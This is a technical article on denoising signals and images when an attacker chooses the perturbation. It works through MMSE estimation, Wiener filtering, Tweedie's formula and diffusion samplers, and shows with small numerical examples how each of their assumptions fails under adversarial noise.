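# Robust denoising of adversarially corrupted inputs to machine learning systems

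## Denoising, and what changes when an attacker supplies the noise

Denoising is the task of estimating a clean signal from a corrupted observation. Cameras, microphones, radio receivers and industrial sensors all add some random error to what they measure, so nearly every system that works from measurements has to denoise them in some form. *Image Denoising* (Elad, Kawar and Vaksman, 2023) found nearly 30,000 papers on denoising images alone.

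Most of that work assumes the noise arises accidentally from physical processes. An attacker may also deliberately alter the images, audio or sensor data that a machine learning system receives, to make it err. Engineers often try to defend such systems by denoising the input first. Whether this helps depends on how well a method designed for random noise handles changes chosen by an attacker.

### The observation model

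Write x for the clean signal, a list of d numbers. The denoiser receives the observation

$$y = x + n + e,$$

where n is random noise and e is the attacker's perturbation. Classical denoising is the case e = 0.

A four-pixel image can illustrate most of what follows. A camera photographs a plain wall, so the four true brightness values are equal, say x = (100, 100, 100, 100) on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The sensor adds noise n = (6, −4, 9, 1), so without an attacker the observation is y = x + n = (106, 96, 109, 101).

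An estimator is any rule f that turns y into a guess f(y) at x, and a denoiser is an estimator for this problem. The usual score for the guess is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between f(y) and x. Leaving the image as it is, with f(y) = y, gives a squared error of 36 + 16 + 81 + 1 = 134.

To do better, the denoiser needs information that y does not contain. Elad and colleagues show why. Under Gaussian noise the clean image that makes the observation most probable is the observation itself, so the method of maximum likelihood hands the noisy picture straight back. The missing ingredient is a prior, p(x), a probability distribution over clean signals that describes which of them are plausible before anyone looks at y. Bayes' rule combines it with the noise model p(y|x) into the posterior,

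$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x),$$

which gives the plausibility of each clean signal once y is known.

Suppose that under the prior, the wall's four pixels are equally bright, and their shared brightness has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 20 across the walls this camera photographs. Suppose also that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation of 10. The four readings average 103, and the noise in that average has variance 100/4 = 25, while the prior variance is 400. The posterior mean is then (400 × 103 + 25 × 120)/425 = 104. Guessing 104 for every pixel gives a total squared error of 4 × 16 = 64, less than half that of the raw image. This posterior mean is the MMSE denoiser, the estimator with the smallest average squared error. *Denoising* (Milanfar and Delbracio, 2024) is one of many works that derive this result.

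### Stationary noise and chosen perturbations

Denoising theory usually assumes that noise is stationary, meaning its statistics stay the same from one moment or pixel to the next. It also assumes that the noise is independent of the signal and has a known distribution, most often Gaussian. A Gaussian is a reasonable choice partly because it keeps the algebra simple. Elad and colleagues also point out that sensor noise is often the sum of many small physical effects, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian.

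Real noise violates these assumptions mildly. Photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, so the noise in a photograph is stronger where the scene is brighter. This dependence on the signal is fixed and known, and a suitable transform of the pixel values largely removes it. Photon noise also does not depend on which denoiser an engineer later installs.

An attacker can choose the perturbation e after seeing x, n and the denoiser f. The perturbations (8, −8, 8, −8) and (8, 8, 8, 8) both change every pixel of the wall by 8 levels. The alternating pattern cancels when the denoiser averages the pixels, so the estimate stays at 104. The uniform pattern raises the average from 103 to 111 and the estimate to about 111.5, which increases the squared error from 64 to roughly 532. An attacker can choose the uniform pattern every time, while random signs would produce it once in sixteen tries on average.

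The gap between the effects of adversarial and random noise widens as the number of pixels grows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its d inputs. If each input can change by at most ε, the most damaging perturbation shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This moves the output by εmd, where m is the average size of a weight. Random noise with mean zero doesn't move the output on average, and its typical effect grows only with the square root of d. For a grey image of 256 × 256 pixels and equal weights, the adversarial perturbation moves the output 256 times as far as a typical random one of the same size per pixel.

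Their experiments also showed this difference. A neural network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of attacked images of handwritten digits. Training with random noise of the same size per pixel as the attack reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on perturbations chosen to cause errors reduced it to 17.9%. The attack was simple by later standards, so the 17.9% figure overstates the defence's strength, but random noise was clearly not an adequate substitute for chosen noise in training.

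### Adversarial examples and budgets

The attacked digits are adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term for modified inputs that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) formally defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that the model misclassifies and whose distance from a natural input x is at most ε. This ε is the attacker's budget. A limit is necessary because an attacker without one could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and no denoiser should undo that.

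A budget means nothing until someone names the norm, the measure of size, that goes with it. Two are standard:

$$\lVert e\rVert_2 = \sqrt{e_1^2 + \dots + e_d^2}, \qquad \lVert e\rVert_\infty = \max_i |e_i|.$$

The perturbation (8, 8, 8, 8) has an ℓ∞ norm of 8 and an ℓ2 norm of 16. An ℓ2 budget of 16 permits both this perturbation and (16, 0, 0, 0), which an ℓ∞ budget of 8 rules out. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels, while an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately but lets the attacker change all of them. When every pixel changes by the same amount, the ratio of the ℓ2 norm to the ℓ∞ norm grows with the size of the image. A change of 8 levels in each of 65,536 pixels has an ℓ2 norm of 2,048.

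Image research mostly uses ℓ∞ budgets, written as fractions of the brightness range. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests software agents that read web pages and act on them, with 8/255 as the imperceptible level and 64/255 as the perceptible one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than 1/255 of the range, because an 8-bit image discards any finer detail.

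Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a norm budget. Someone writing malware can change as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a necessary test because a system that fails against small, well-defined perturbations will almost certainly fail against looser, more realistic ones. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of how a system would handle those realistic attacks.

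### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what a defence is supposed to withstand, including how large the attacker's perturbation can be and how much the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and might, for example, know a model's architecture but not its parameters.

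These labels are ambiguous when the defence is a separate denoiser, because the attacker may know about the classifier but not the denoiser. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that clean an image by compressing it, a black-box attacker may use the classifier's gradients, which show how each pixel affects its output, but does not know that a defence exists. Lin and colleagues use "grey-box" for almost the same attacker, one who knows the model and the task but not the denoiser. A grey-box attacker in *Keep It Real* knows about the defence and can run inputs through it, but cannot compute gradients through it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already complained that researchers use these words with too many meanings. When reading a robustness figure, it is safer to ignore the label and check what the attacker knew about the model and about the denoiser.

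Carlini and colleagues argue that the answer to both should be "everything". They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep small secrets that are easy to replace and hard to extract, such as a cryptographic key. Fresh random numbers drawn for each input qualify, provided the attacker knows their distribution. This matters because many denoisers add noise themselves. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence and optimised against it.

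### Standard risk and robust risk

With a budget in place there are two ways to score a denoiser:

$$\underbrace{R_0(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x+n) - x\rVert_2^2}_{\text{standard risk}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert e\rVert \le \varepsilon} \lVert f(x+n+e) - x\rVert_2^2\Big]}_{\text{robust risk}}$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over clean signals and random noise. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel, 2023) uses this form of the robust risk with an ℓ2 budget. Setting ε to zero gives the standard risk. For the wall denoiser, the standard risk is about 94, and the robust risk with an ℓ2 budget of 16 is about 554.

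The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker picks a new e for every observation, after the random noise has been drawn. If the maximum were outside the average, the attacker would have to commit to one perturbation, or one distribution of perturbations, before seeing any input, and could do less harm.

The robust risk is also harder to measure than the standard risk. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples give a good estimate of the standard risk. Measuring the robust risk exactly requires the worst perturbation of each input, which usually can't be found for a neural network, so researchers search for a bad one instead. The common method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the error and pulls it back whenever the perturbation exceeds the budget. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising* (2022) describes this approach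 for image denoisers, measuring robustness by the distance between the output and the clean image. Such a search can only underestimate the robust risk, since a better attack might find a worse perturbation.

Random testing is no substitute for adversarial testing. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who looks for it may find it directly.

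### Recovering the signal and preserving the decision

Both risks measure how close the estimate is to the clean signal. The owner of a machine learning system often cares about something else, namely whether the model behind the denoiser still gives the right answer. If g is that model, c the correct answer and L a penalty for a wrong one, the quantity to keep small is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert e\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x+n+e)),\, c\big)\Big].$$

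Suppose the model calls a wall dark when its brightness is below 110 and light otherwise. The uniform perturbation above raised the estimate from 104 to 111.5, so it also changed the label. But a larger squared error doesn't always mean a wrong label. If a wall's true brightness is 60 and the estimate is 90, the squared error is 3,600 and the model still correctly calls the wall dark, whereas an estimate of 111 for a wall of true brightness 109 gives the wrong label with a squared error of only 16.

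The same thing happens on a larger scale in image classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues changed how GoogLeNet, a network for recognising photographs, classified an image by adding a perturbation about the size of the smallest step in pixel value that an 8-bit image can store. Even before denoising, the attacked image had very low squared error relative to the clean one, so a denoiser can score very well on recovery and still leave the attack in place.

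Denoising can also remove details that a system needs. The MMSE denoiser returns an average of all the plausible clean signals, and Milanfar and Delbracio note that this averaging blurs detail, especially when the noise is strong. Lin and colleagues observe that an agent's decision may rest on one product photo or a few strokes of text. Blurring those strokes would barely increase the squared error summed over a whole page, but it could still lead the agent to a wrong answer.

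Theoretical results for one goal do not automatically apply to the other either. Researchers commonly define a classifier's robustness as the distance from an input to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. Krainovic and colleagues point out that signal recovery has no such boundary, so we can learn little about denoisers from geometric results about classifiers.

### Three kinds of attacker

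Some attackers choose the distribution of the noise. The standard case is a jammer who interferes with a radio link. In *On Optimal Jamming Over an Additive Noise Channel* (Akyol, Rose and Başar, 2013), the jammer sees the source signal and can add anything to the transmission, subject to a limit on average power, 𝔼[e²] ≤ P. So if P = 64, the jammer can add ±8 all the time, or ±80 one time in a hundred. The receiver tries to minimise the mean squared error and the jammer tries to maximise it, which makes the problem a game. Its solution is a saddle point, a set of strategies where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

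Other attackers perturb each input separately within a fixed budget, ‖e‖ ≤ ε. This is the attacker in the robust risk and in most machine learning research. The budget is not averaged across inputs, so making smaller changes to some inputs does not let the attacker exceed ε on later ones.

A third kind of attacker replaces a few of the measurements with arbitrary values. At most q entries of e are nonzero, but those entries can be as large as the attacker likes. If the attacker sets the first pixel of the wall to 255, the wall denoiser's estimate rises from 104 to about 139. On a sensor whose readings have no upper limit, the attacker could raise the estimate without limit.

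*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) applied this model to industrial control systems, which have been attacked in practice. In 2000, an attacker took over valve controllers in the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, and released a million litres of sewage into a hotel's grounds, a park and a river. Control engineers had usually assumed that disturbances were bounded or followed some probability law. Fawzi and colleagues saw no reason to assume either when an attacker chooses the disturbance. They did assume that the set of captured sensors stays the same over time, reasoning that a sensor takes a long time to capture and that an attacker would not give it up afterwards.

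In *Secure State Estimation*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) leave ordinary noise out of their basic estimation model, and adding it makes an attacker harder to detect. They point out that without noise, two untampered sensors measuring the same thing agree exactly, so a tampered one is immediately obvious. With noise, the untampered sensors also disagree, and a small enough false change to a reading looks like noise.

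## Building the best denoiser for random noise

Without an attacker, e = 0 and the observation is y = x + n. The wall example used the posterior mean as its MMSE denoiser without proving that no other estimator has a smaller average squared error. The proof is short and requires no assumption about the noise distribution. Most of the work in denoising is computing or approximating the posterior mean, which does require assumptions about the noise.

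### Why the posterior mean has the smallest average error

Fix an observation y and write m(y) = 𝔼[x | y] for the posterior mean. For any guess z, expanding the square around m(y) gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z-x\rVert_2^2 \,\big|\, y\big] = \lVert z-m(y)\rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-m(y)\rVert_2^2 \,\big|\, y\big].$$

The cross term vanishes because x − m(y) averages to zero once y is fixed. The last term does not depend on z, so z = m(y) is the best guess. This holds for every y, and averaging over observations gives the standard risk of any denoiser f:

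$$R_0(f) = R_0(m) + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(y)-m(y)\rVert_2^2.$$

Robbins completed the same square for a single unknown number in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956). The smallest achievable risk, R₀(m), is the average posterior variance. For the wall, this is 400 × 25/425 ≈ 23.5 per pixel, or about 94 over four pixels.

The posterior mean is guaranteed to have the lowest squared error only on average over all the walls that could have produced the readings, weighted by their plausibility. On the wall in the earlier example, the plain average of the four readings did better, with a squared error of 36 compared with 64 for the posterior mean.

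### Shrinkage in the Gaussian case

Suppose x is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is an independent Gaussian with variance σ² = 0.16. The posterior is then Gaussian too, and its mean is a multiple of the observation:

$$m(y) = \frac{1}{1+0.16}\,y = 0.862\,y.$$

To check this, consider the denoiser f(y) = ay, where a is a constant. Its risk is (1 − a)² + 0.16a², where the first term is the error from shrinking the signal and the second is the error from the remaining noise. Leaving the observation unchanged (a = 1) gives a risk of 0.16. The minimum is at a = 1/1.16, where the two terms are 0.019 and 0.119 and the risk is 0.138. The risk falls because shrinking the observation reduces the noise error by more than it distorts the signal.

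That calculation used only the two variances and the fact that signal and noise are uncorrelated, so 0.862y is the best linear denoiser for any uncorrelated signal and noise with these variances. If both are Gaussian, it is also the best of all denoisers, linear or nonlinear.

With several pixels, the same shrinkage applies along each direction in which the signal varies. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) derives the general rule for a Gaussian signal. The denoiser subtracts the mean, multiplies the component along each principal direction of the covariance by λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the signal's variance in that direction, and adds the mean back. It deletes any component along a direction in which the signal never varies.

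The four-pixel wall is an extreme case because its pixels are always equally bright. Its only direction of variation is (1, 1, 1, 1), with λ = 4 × 400 = 1,600. The denoiser multiplies the component in that direction by 1,600/1,700 = 0.94 and removes the components in the other three directions. It therefore removed the alternating perturbation but kept 94% of the uniform one.

### The Wiener filter

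For a long recording or a large image, finding the principal directions from scratch is expensive. Stationarity makes it easy. If the signal is stationary, its frequency components are uncorrelated with one another (exactly so for an endless signal, and approximately for a long one). The principal directions are then simply the frequencies, and the variances are the signal's power spectrum S(ω). The best linear denoiser multiplies each frequency component of the observation by

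$$H(\omega) = \frac{S(\omega)}{S(\omega)+\sigma^2},$$

where the noise is white, meaning it has equal power σ² at every frequency. For other stationary noise, the noise spectrum takes the place of σ². This is the Wiener filter, which Norbert Wiener developed in the 1940s and Andrey Kolmogorov derived independently for signals measured at discrete times. The formula above uses the whole recording. A filter that has to run in real time can use only the past, which makes the solution harder to derive.

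For example, suppose two frequencies have signal powers of 4 and 0.04, and each has a noise power of 0.16. The filter multiplies the strong component by 0.96 and the weak one by 0.2, for a total error of 0.186. The best single multiplier for both would leave a total error of 0.297.

Photographs are not stationary, because a patch of sky and the edge of a roof have very different statistics. *Image Modeling* (Tekalp, 2026), a review of six decades of image priors, explains that a stationary model treats a picture as one uniform texture, and that filters built on it produce ringing near edges. One remedy was to let the model's mean and variance differ from pixel to pixel. The resulting filter smooths flat regions heavily but changes edges little, because the local signal variance at edges is large compared with the noise.

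### Tweedie's formula

So far the denoiser has needed a model of the clean signal. For Gaussian noise there is another route, which uses only the distribution of the noisy observations. Let p(y) be their density, and write φ for the density of Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. An observation is a clean signal plus noise, so

$$p(y) = \int \varphi(y-x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

Differentiating a Gaussian density brings down a factor that is linear in the noise: ∇φ(y − x) = φ(y − x)(x − y)/σ². Differentiate both sides with respect to y and divide by p(y). By Bayes' rule, φ(y − x)p(x)/p(y) is the posterior, so the integral becomes a posterior average:

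$$\nabla \log p(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]-y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[x\mid y] = y+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(y).$$

The gradient ∇ log p(y) is called the score. It points towards places where noisy observations are more common, and the best denoiser adds σ² times the score to y. In the Gaussian example, noisy observations have variance 1.16, so the score is −y/1.16 and the denoiser returns y − 0.16y/1.16 = 0.862y, as before.

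Robbins published a version of this result for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian, and thanked the statistician Maurice Tweedie for the example. Miyasawa published it independently in 1961 (Hyvärinen, 2024, *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising*). Robbins wanted to estimate many unknown quantities of the same kind without knowing their prior. The formula makes this possible because the prior appears only through p(y), which a statistician can estimate from past observations. *Least Squares Estimation Without Priors or Supervision* (Raphan and Simoncelli) later addressed the general problem of finding the least-squares estimator using only noisy measurements and the known statistics of the measurement process.

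The second derivative of log p(y) is useful too. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give the posterior covariance as

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid y] = \sigma^2 I+\sigma^4\,\nabla^2\log p(y).$$

For the Gaussian example, this is 0.16 − 0.0256/1.16 = 0.138, the minimum risk found above. The same second derivative determines how far the estimate moves when y changes slightly.

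### What happens when the noise is not Gaussian

The derivation relied on the gradient of the log density of the noise being linear in the noise, which is true only of a Gaussian. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) gives the general identity for additive noise with density q that is independent of the signal:

$$\nabla\log p(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_y \log q(y-x)\,\big|\,y\big].$$

Laplace noise has density proportional to exp(−|n|/b), with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The gradient of its log-density depends only on the sign of the noise, so the score multiplied by b equals the posterior probability that x lies above y minus the probability that it lies below. A denoiser that applied Tweedie's formula would use this difference in probabilities as if it were a distance.

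Other kinds of noise need other formulas. Robbins derived one for Poisson counts, such as a camera's photon counts. If p(k) is the share of past counts equal to k, the estimate of the underlying rate after observing k is (k + 1)p(k + 1)/p(k). For example, if 500 earlier readings were 3 and 400 were 4, the estimate for a new reading of 3 is 4 × 400/500 = 3.2. *Tweedie Calculus* (Torres, 2026) works out when formulas of this type exist for additive noise and derives posterior means for several non-Gaussian cases, including the Laplace noise used to protect privacy in published statistics.

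Even with Gaussian noise, the variance used in the formula has to be right. In the running example, suppose an engineer has the correct score but believes σ² is 0.32 when it is 0.16. The formula then gives 0.724y, which has a risk of 0.16, no better than leaving the observation alone.

A related problem arises when a denoiser is part of an algorithm that reconstructs images from indirect measurements, such as medical scans. *Physics Matters in PnP* (Wolf, Fadili and colleagues, 2026) proves error bounds for one such algorithm. The bounds favour processing the measurements so that the noise reaching the denoiser has a distribution close to the one it was built for.

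### A signal with two possible values

A signal x that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, such as one bit sent over a radio link, also has mean 0 and variance 1. If the noise variance is still 0.16, the best linear denoiser is still 0.862y, with a risk of 0.138, but a non-linear denoiser can do much better.

Bayes' rule compares how well the two values explain y. The ratio of the posterior probability of +1 to that of −1 is

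$$\frac{\exp\!\big(-(y-1)^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\exp\!\big(-(y+1)^2/2\sigma^2\big)} = e^{2y/\sigma^2}.$$

The posterior mean is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, so

$$m(y) = \frac{e^{2y/\sigma^2}-1}{e^{2y/\sigma^2}+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{y}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Tweedie's formula gives the same answer. The density of the observations is proportional to exp(−y²/2σ²) cosh(y/σ²), so its score is (tanh(y/σ²) − y)/σ². Multiplying the score by σ² and adding y gives tanh(y/σ²).

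An observation of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.996, because a signal of −1 would require noise of 1.5, nearly four standard deviations. An observation of 0.1 gives 0.555, meaning a 78% probability that the signal is +1. Averaged over all observations, the risk is 0.019, about a seventh of the linear denoiser's. Most of the remaining error comes from observations near zero, where the curve is steepest.

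The tanh denoiser is a limiting case of the MMSE denoiser for a clean signal drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, such as one cluster for each type of object. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* shows that this denoiser applies a separate shrinkage denoiser for each cluster and averages their outputs, weighted by the posterior probability of each cluster. If there are two clusters and they shrink to the points +1 and −1, their denoisers always return +1 and −1, and the weighted average is the tanh.

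### Why a trained network approximates the posterior mean

Nobody can write down the prior for photographs, but collecting photographs is easy. The standard approach is to take clean images x₁, …, x_N, add noise to each, and train a neural network D to undo it by minimising

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert D(x_i+n_i)-x_i\rVert_2^2.$$

With enough images, this average approaches the standard risk of D, and the posterior mean has the smallest standard risk of any function. *Random Walks with Tweedie* (Park, McCann and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to justify treating a well-trained denoiser as an approximate MMSE estimator.

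The two-valued signal shows how this happens without the network computing a posterior. Among training observations close to 0.1, about 78% have target +1 and 22% have target −1. The network has to give nearly the same output for all of them, and the output with the smallest average squared error is the average of their targets, 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56.

The network and its training data limit how accurate the approximation can be. The training loss weights each error by how often similar observations occur, so a network can be badly wrong about rare observations while barely raising its average loss. Lai and colleagues likewise note that scores are less accurate in regions with few training examples.

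A trained denoiser also gives an estimate of the score. Rearranging Tweedie's formula,

$$\nabla\log p(y) \approx \frac{D(y)-y}{\sigma^2}.$$

Dividing by σ² magnifies the denoiser's errors when the noise is weak. An error of 0.01 in its output becomes an error of 0.06 in the score at σ² = 0.16, and 1 at σ² = 0.01. The result is the score of the noisy observations rather than of the clean signals. Hyvärinen stresses this difference because many sampling methods need the clean score. The two scores agree only as σ approaches zero.

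*Universal Local Error and Realized Amplification for the First-Order EDM Predictor* (2026) sets out four equivalent ways to describe the same trained function: the change a denoiser makes to its input, a prediction of the noise, the score, and the velocity of a flow that carries noisy data towards clean data. Converting between them takes only a little algebra. For example, if a network predicts the noise in units of σ, subtracting σ times its output from y gives the MMSE denoiser. Any network trained in one of these forms on the right kind of data can therefore serve as a denoiser.

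Sometimes no clean examples exist, as with a telescope that has never taken a noise-free picture. Stein's unbiased risk estimate, usually shortened to SURE, then replaces the squared error with a quantity that depends only on the noisy observation:

$$\lVert f(y)-y\rVert_2^2+2\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial y_i}(y)-d\sigma^2.$$

The first term measures how much the denoiser changes its input, and the second corrects for how strongly its output depends on the noise. The sum of the terms, averaged over Gaussian noise of variance σ², equals the true mean squared error. For f(y) = 0.862y, the three terms average 0.022, 0.276 and −0.160, which add up to 0.138. Lai and colleagues show that minimising SURE also gives the posterior mean. Like Tweedie's formula, SURE requires Gaussian noise and a correct value of σ².

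### How a diffusion model chains denoisers

A diffusion model generates new images by denoising repeatedly. Its network receives a noisy image and the noise level σ, and training covers levels from barely visible noise to noise that hides the image completely. The network thus learns an MMSE denoiser for each level.

Lai and colleagues explain why one noise level would not be enough. With weak noise alone, the sampler gets stuck because the regions between clusters of images contain few examples to guide it. With strong noise alone, it learns only the coarse structure and produces blurred images.

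Generation starts from pure noise at the highest level and works down through σ₀ > σ₁ > σ₂ and so on. Park and colleagues show that several well-known samplers follow one template and differ mainly in their step sizes and the amount of noise they add. One version of the template takes the step

$$y_{k+1} = y_k+\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_{k+1}^2}{\sigma_k^2}\Big)\big(D(y_k,\sigma_k)-y_k\big)+\sqrt{\sigma_k^2-\sigma_{k+1}^2}\;z_k,$$

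where z_k is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1. The sampler moves part of the way towards the current estimate of the clean image, adds a smaller amount of new noise, and repeats at the next level. At high noise the estimate is close to an average of all training images, so early steps settle only the broad layout. Later steps add detail. Such samplers often need hundreds or thousands of steps, and each step has to wait for the previous one.

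When the input is ambiguous, the fresh noise can determine which value of the two-valued signal the sampler ends at. Suppose the sampler is at y = 0.1 with σ² = 0.16, and the next level is σ² = 0.08. The denoiser's estimate is 0.555, and the sampler moves halfway there, to 0.327. If the fresh noise is zero, the denoiser at the next level returns tanh(0.327/0.08) = 0.999, and the chain has nearly settled on +1. If the fresh noise is −0.4, the chain moves to −0.073, the next estimate is −0.72, and the chain will probably end at −1. A real sampler takes much smaller steps, but fresh noise settles ambiguous cases in the same way.

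The chain can also start from a real observation y instead of pure noise. If y contains Gaussian noise of level σ, the sampler starts at that level. With accurate denoisers and small steps, the result is a random draw from the posterior p(x | y), called a posterior sample. Some defences add noise to a classifier's input and then clean it with this kind of procedure.

Other samplers add no fresh noise and follow a fixed path, so the same starting y always gives the same output. For the two-valued signal, that output is +1 when y is positive and −1 when y is negative.

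Hyvärinen proposed a sampler that repeatedly adds noise to the current sample, always at the same noise level, and then takes half of the step in Tweedie's formula. The Gaussian example, where noisy observations have variance 1.16 and clean signals have variance 1, shows why half a step makes sense. The full step multiplies the observations by 0.862 and leaves a variance of 0.862, so its outputs vary less than clean signals. Half the step multiplies them by 0.931 and leaves a variance of 1.006, which is close to the clean variance.

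### Posterior mean and posterior sample

A posterior mean and a posterior sample can be very different. For the observation 0.1, the posterior mean is 0.555, a value the signal never takes. A posterior sample is +1 with probability 78% and −1 otherwise, so it is always a value the signal can take, but sometimes the wrong one.

In images, the mean looks blurry. If a noisy patch could be grass with its blades in any of a thousand arrangements, the average of those arrangements is a smooth green. A sample shows just one arrangement, so it looks sharp, but its blades are probably not where the real ones were. Tekalp describes this as a trade-off between distortion (the error relative to the true image) and perceptual quality (how natural the result looks).

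A perfect posterior sampler has exactly twice the standard risk of the MMSE denoiser. Given y, the true signal and a posterior sample are independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared difference between them is twice the posterior variance. Averaging k independent samples reduces the factor from 2 to 1 + 1/k. Averaging ten samples therefore brings the risk within 10% of the minimum, but it also brings back most of the blur.

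For the signal of +1 or −1 with noise variance 0.16, the denoisers compare as follows:

| Denoiser | Output for y = 0.1 | Standard risk |
|---|---|---|
| Observation left alone | 0.1 | 0.160 |
| Best linear denoiser, 0.862y | 0.086 | 0.138 |
| Posterior sample | +1 (78%) or −1 (22%) | 0.038 |
| More probable value, the sign of y | +1 | 0.025 |
| Posterior mean, tanh(y/σ²) | 0.555 | 0.019 |

We can't tell from squared error alone which of these is best when the output goes to another model. A classifier trained on sharp photographs may do poorly on a blurred average, but a sharp sample can contain a plausible detail that was never in the scene, such as a different digit on a price tag.

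### The assumptions behind each result

All of these results assume that chance alone produced the observation. The specific assumptions differ from one to the next:

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The posterior mean has the smallest risk | Signals and observations follow the joint distribution used to compute the posterior; the goal is a small squared error on average |
| Shrinkage by 1/(1 + σ²) is the best linear denoiser | The signal has mean 0 and variance 1; the noise has mean 0 and known variance σ², and is uncorrelated with the signal |
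| The same shrinkage is the best denoiser of any kind | In addition, signal and noise are Gaussian and independent |
| Wiener filter | Signal and noise are stationary and uncorrelated with each other, and their power spectra are known |
| Tweedie's formula and SURE | The noise is Gaussian, independent of the signal and of known variance; Tweedie's formula also needs the score of the distribution that produced y |
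| The tanh denoiser | The signal is +1 or −1 with equal probability; the noise is Gaussian, independent of the signal and of known variance |
| A trained network approximates the posterior mean | Inputs in use follow the same distribution as the training pairs; the network is flexible enough, with enough data and successful training |
| A diffusion chain returns a posterior sample | The starting point is a clean signal plus independent Gaussian noise of the stated level; the denoisers are accurate along the whole path; the steps are small and include fresh noise |

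## How that denoiser fails under attack

An attacker can violate four assumptions about the noise: that it is Gaussian, has a known level, and depends on neither the clean signal nor the denoiser. Some of these violations degrade denoising far more than others.

### What each broken assumption costs

In the Gaussian example, with a noise variance of 0.16, the denoiser 0.862y has a standard risk of 0.138. Once an attacker adds a perturbation e, the error of the estimate is

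$$\underbrace{0.862\,n-0.138\,x}_{r}+0.862\,e,$$

where r is the error the denoiser makes anyway. The damage depends on the size of e and on how e relates to r. In every case below, e has a mean square of 0.04.

Suppose first that e is extra Gaussian noise, independent of everything else. The risk then rises by 0.862² × 0.04 = 0.030, to 0.168. Hardly any of this increase comes from the engineer assuming too low a noise level, since a denoiser built for the true noise variance of 0.20 would still have a risk of 0.167.

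If a coin toss sets e to +0.2 or −0.2, the noise is no longer Gaussian, but the linear denoiser's risk is still 0.168 because it depends only on the variances. A nonlinear denoiser's risk can also depend on the shape of the noise distribution. For a signal of +1 or −1 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5, the best denoiser is tanh(4y), with a risk of 0.069. If the noise is instead zero 84% of the time and +1.25 or −1.25 with probability 8% each, its variance is the same, but the risk of tanh(4y) rises to 0.248 because the rare large values can carry the observation past zero.

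In the Gaussian example, an attacker who knows the sign of x can choose e with the opposite sign. The denoiser already shrinks the signal, so this adds to an existing error and raises the risk to 0.206. An attacker who also sees the noise and knows the multiplier 0.862 can compute r and give e the same sign as r. That raises the risk to 0.270, which is almost double the original and is the robust risk for a budget of 0.2.

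| Perturbation | Assumption it breaks | Risk of 0.862y |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.138 |
| Independent Gaussian, variance 0.04 | Known level | 0.168 |
| ±0.2 by coin toss | Known level, Gaussian shape | 0.168 |
| 0.2 against the sign of x | Also independence from the signal | 0.206 |
| 0.2 in the direction of the existing error | Also independence from the estimator | 0.270 |

With a single number, the attacker can choose only a size and a sign. With thousands of pixels they can also choose a direction.

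### The energy argument

Krainovic and colleagues analyse signals that lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels but the clean signals vary in only 100 directions. If the signal is Gaussian and varies equally in all 100, the MMSE denoiser projects the observation onto those directions and shrinks the result slightly, as it did for the wall.

Gaussian noise spreads its energy (the sum of its squared values) evenly over all 10,000 directions, so the projection leaves 1% of it. But the projection removes none of a perturbation that lies inside the subspace, so it adds 100 times as much squared error to the output as Gaussian noise of equal energy.

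If the signal and the noise each have an average energy of 1, the projection leaves noise energy of 0.01, the shrinkage factor is 1/1.01 = 0.99, and the standard risk is 0.0099. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can add energy of 0.01, a hundredth of the original noise energy. Spreading it at random adds about 0.0001 to the risk, but placing it in the subspace, along the error the denoiser already makes, raises the risk to about 0.039, four times the standard risk.

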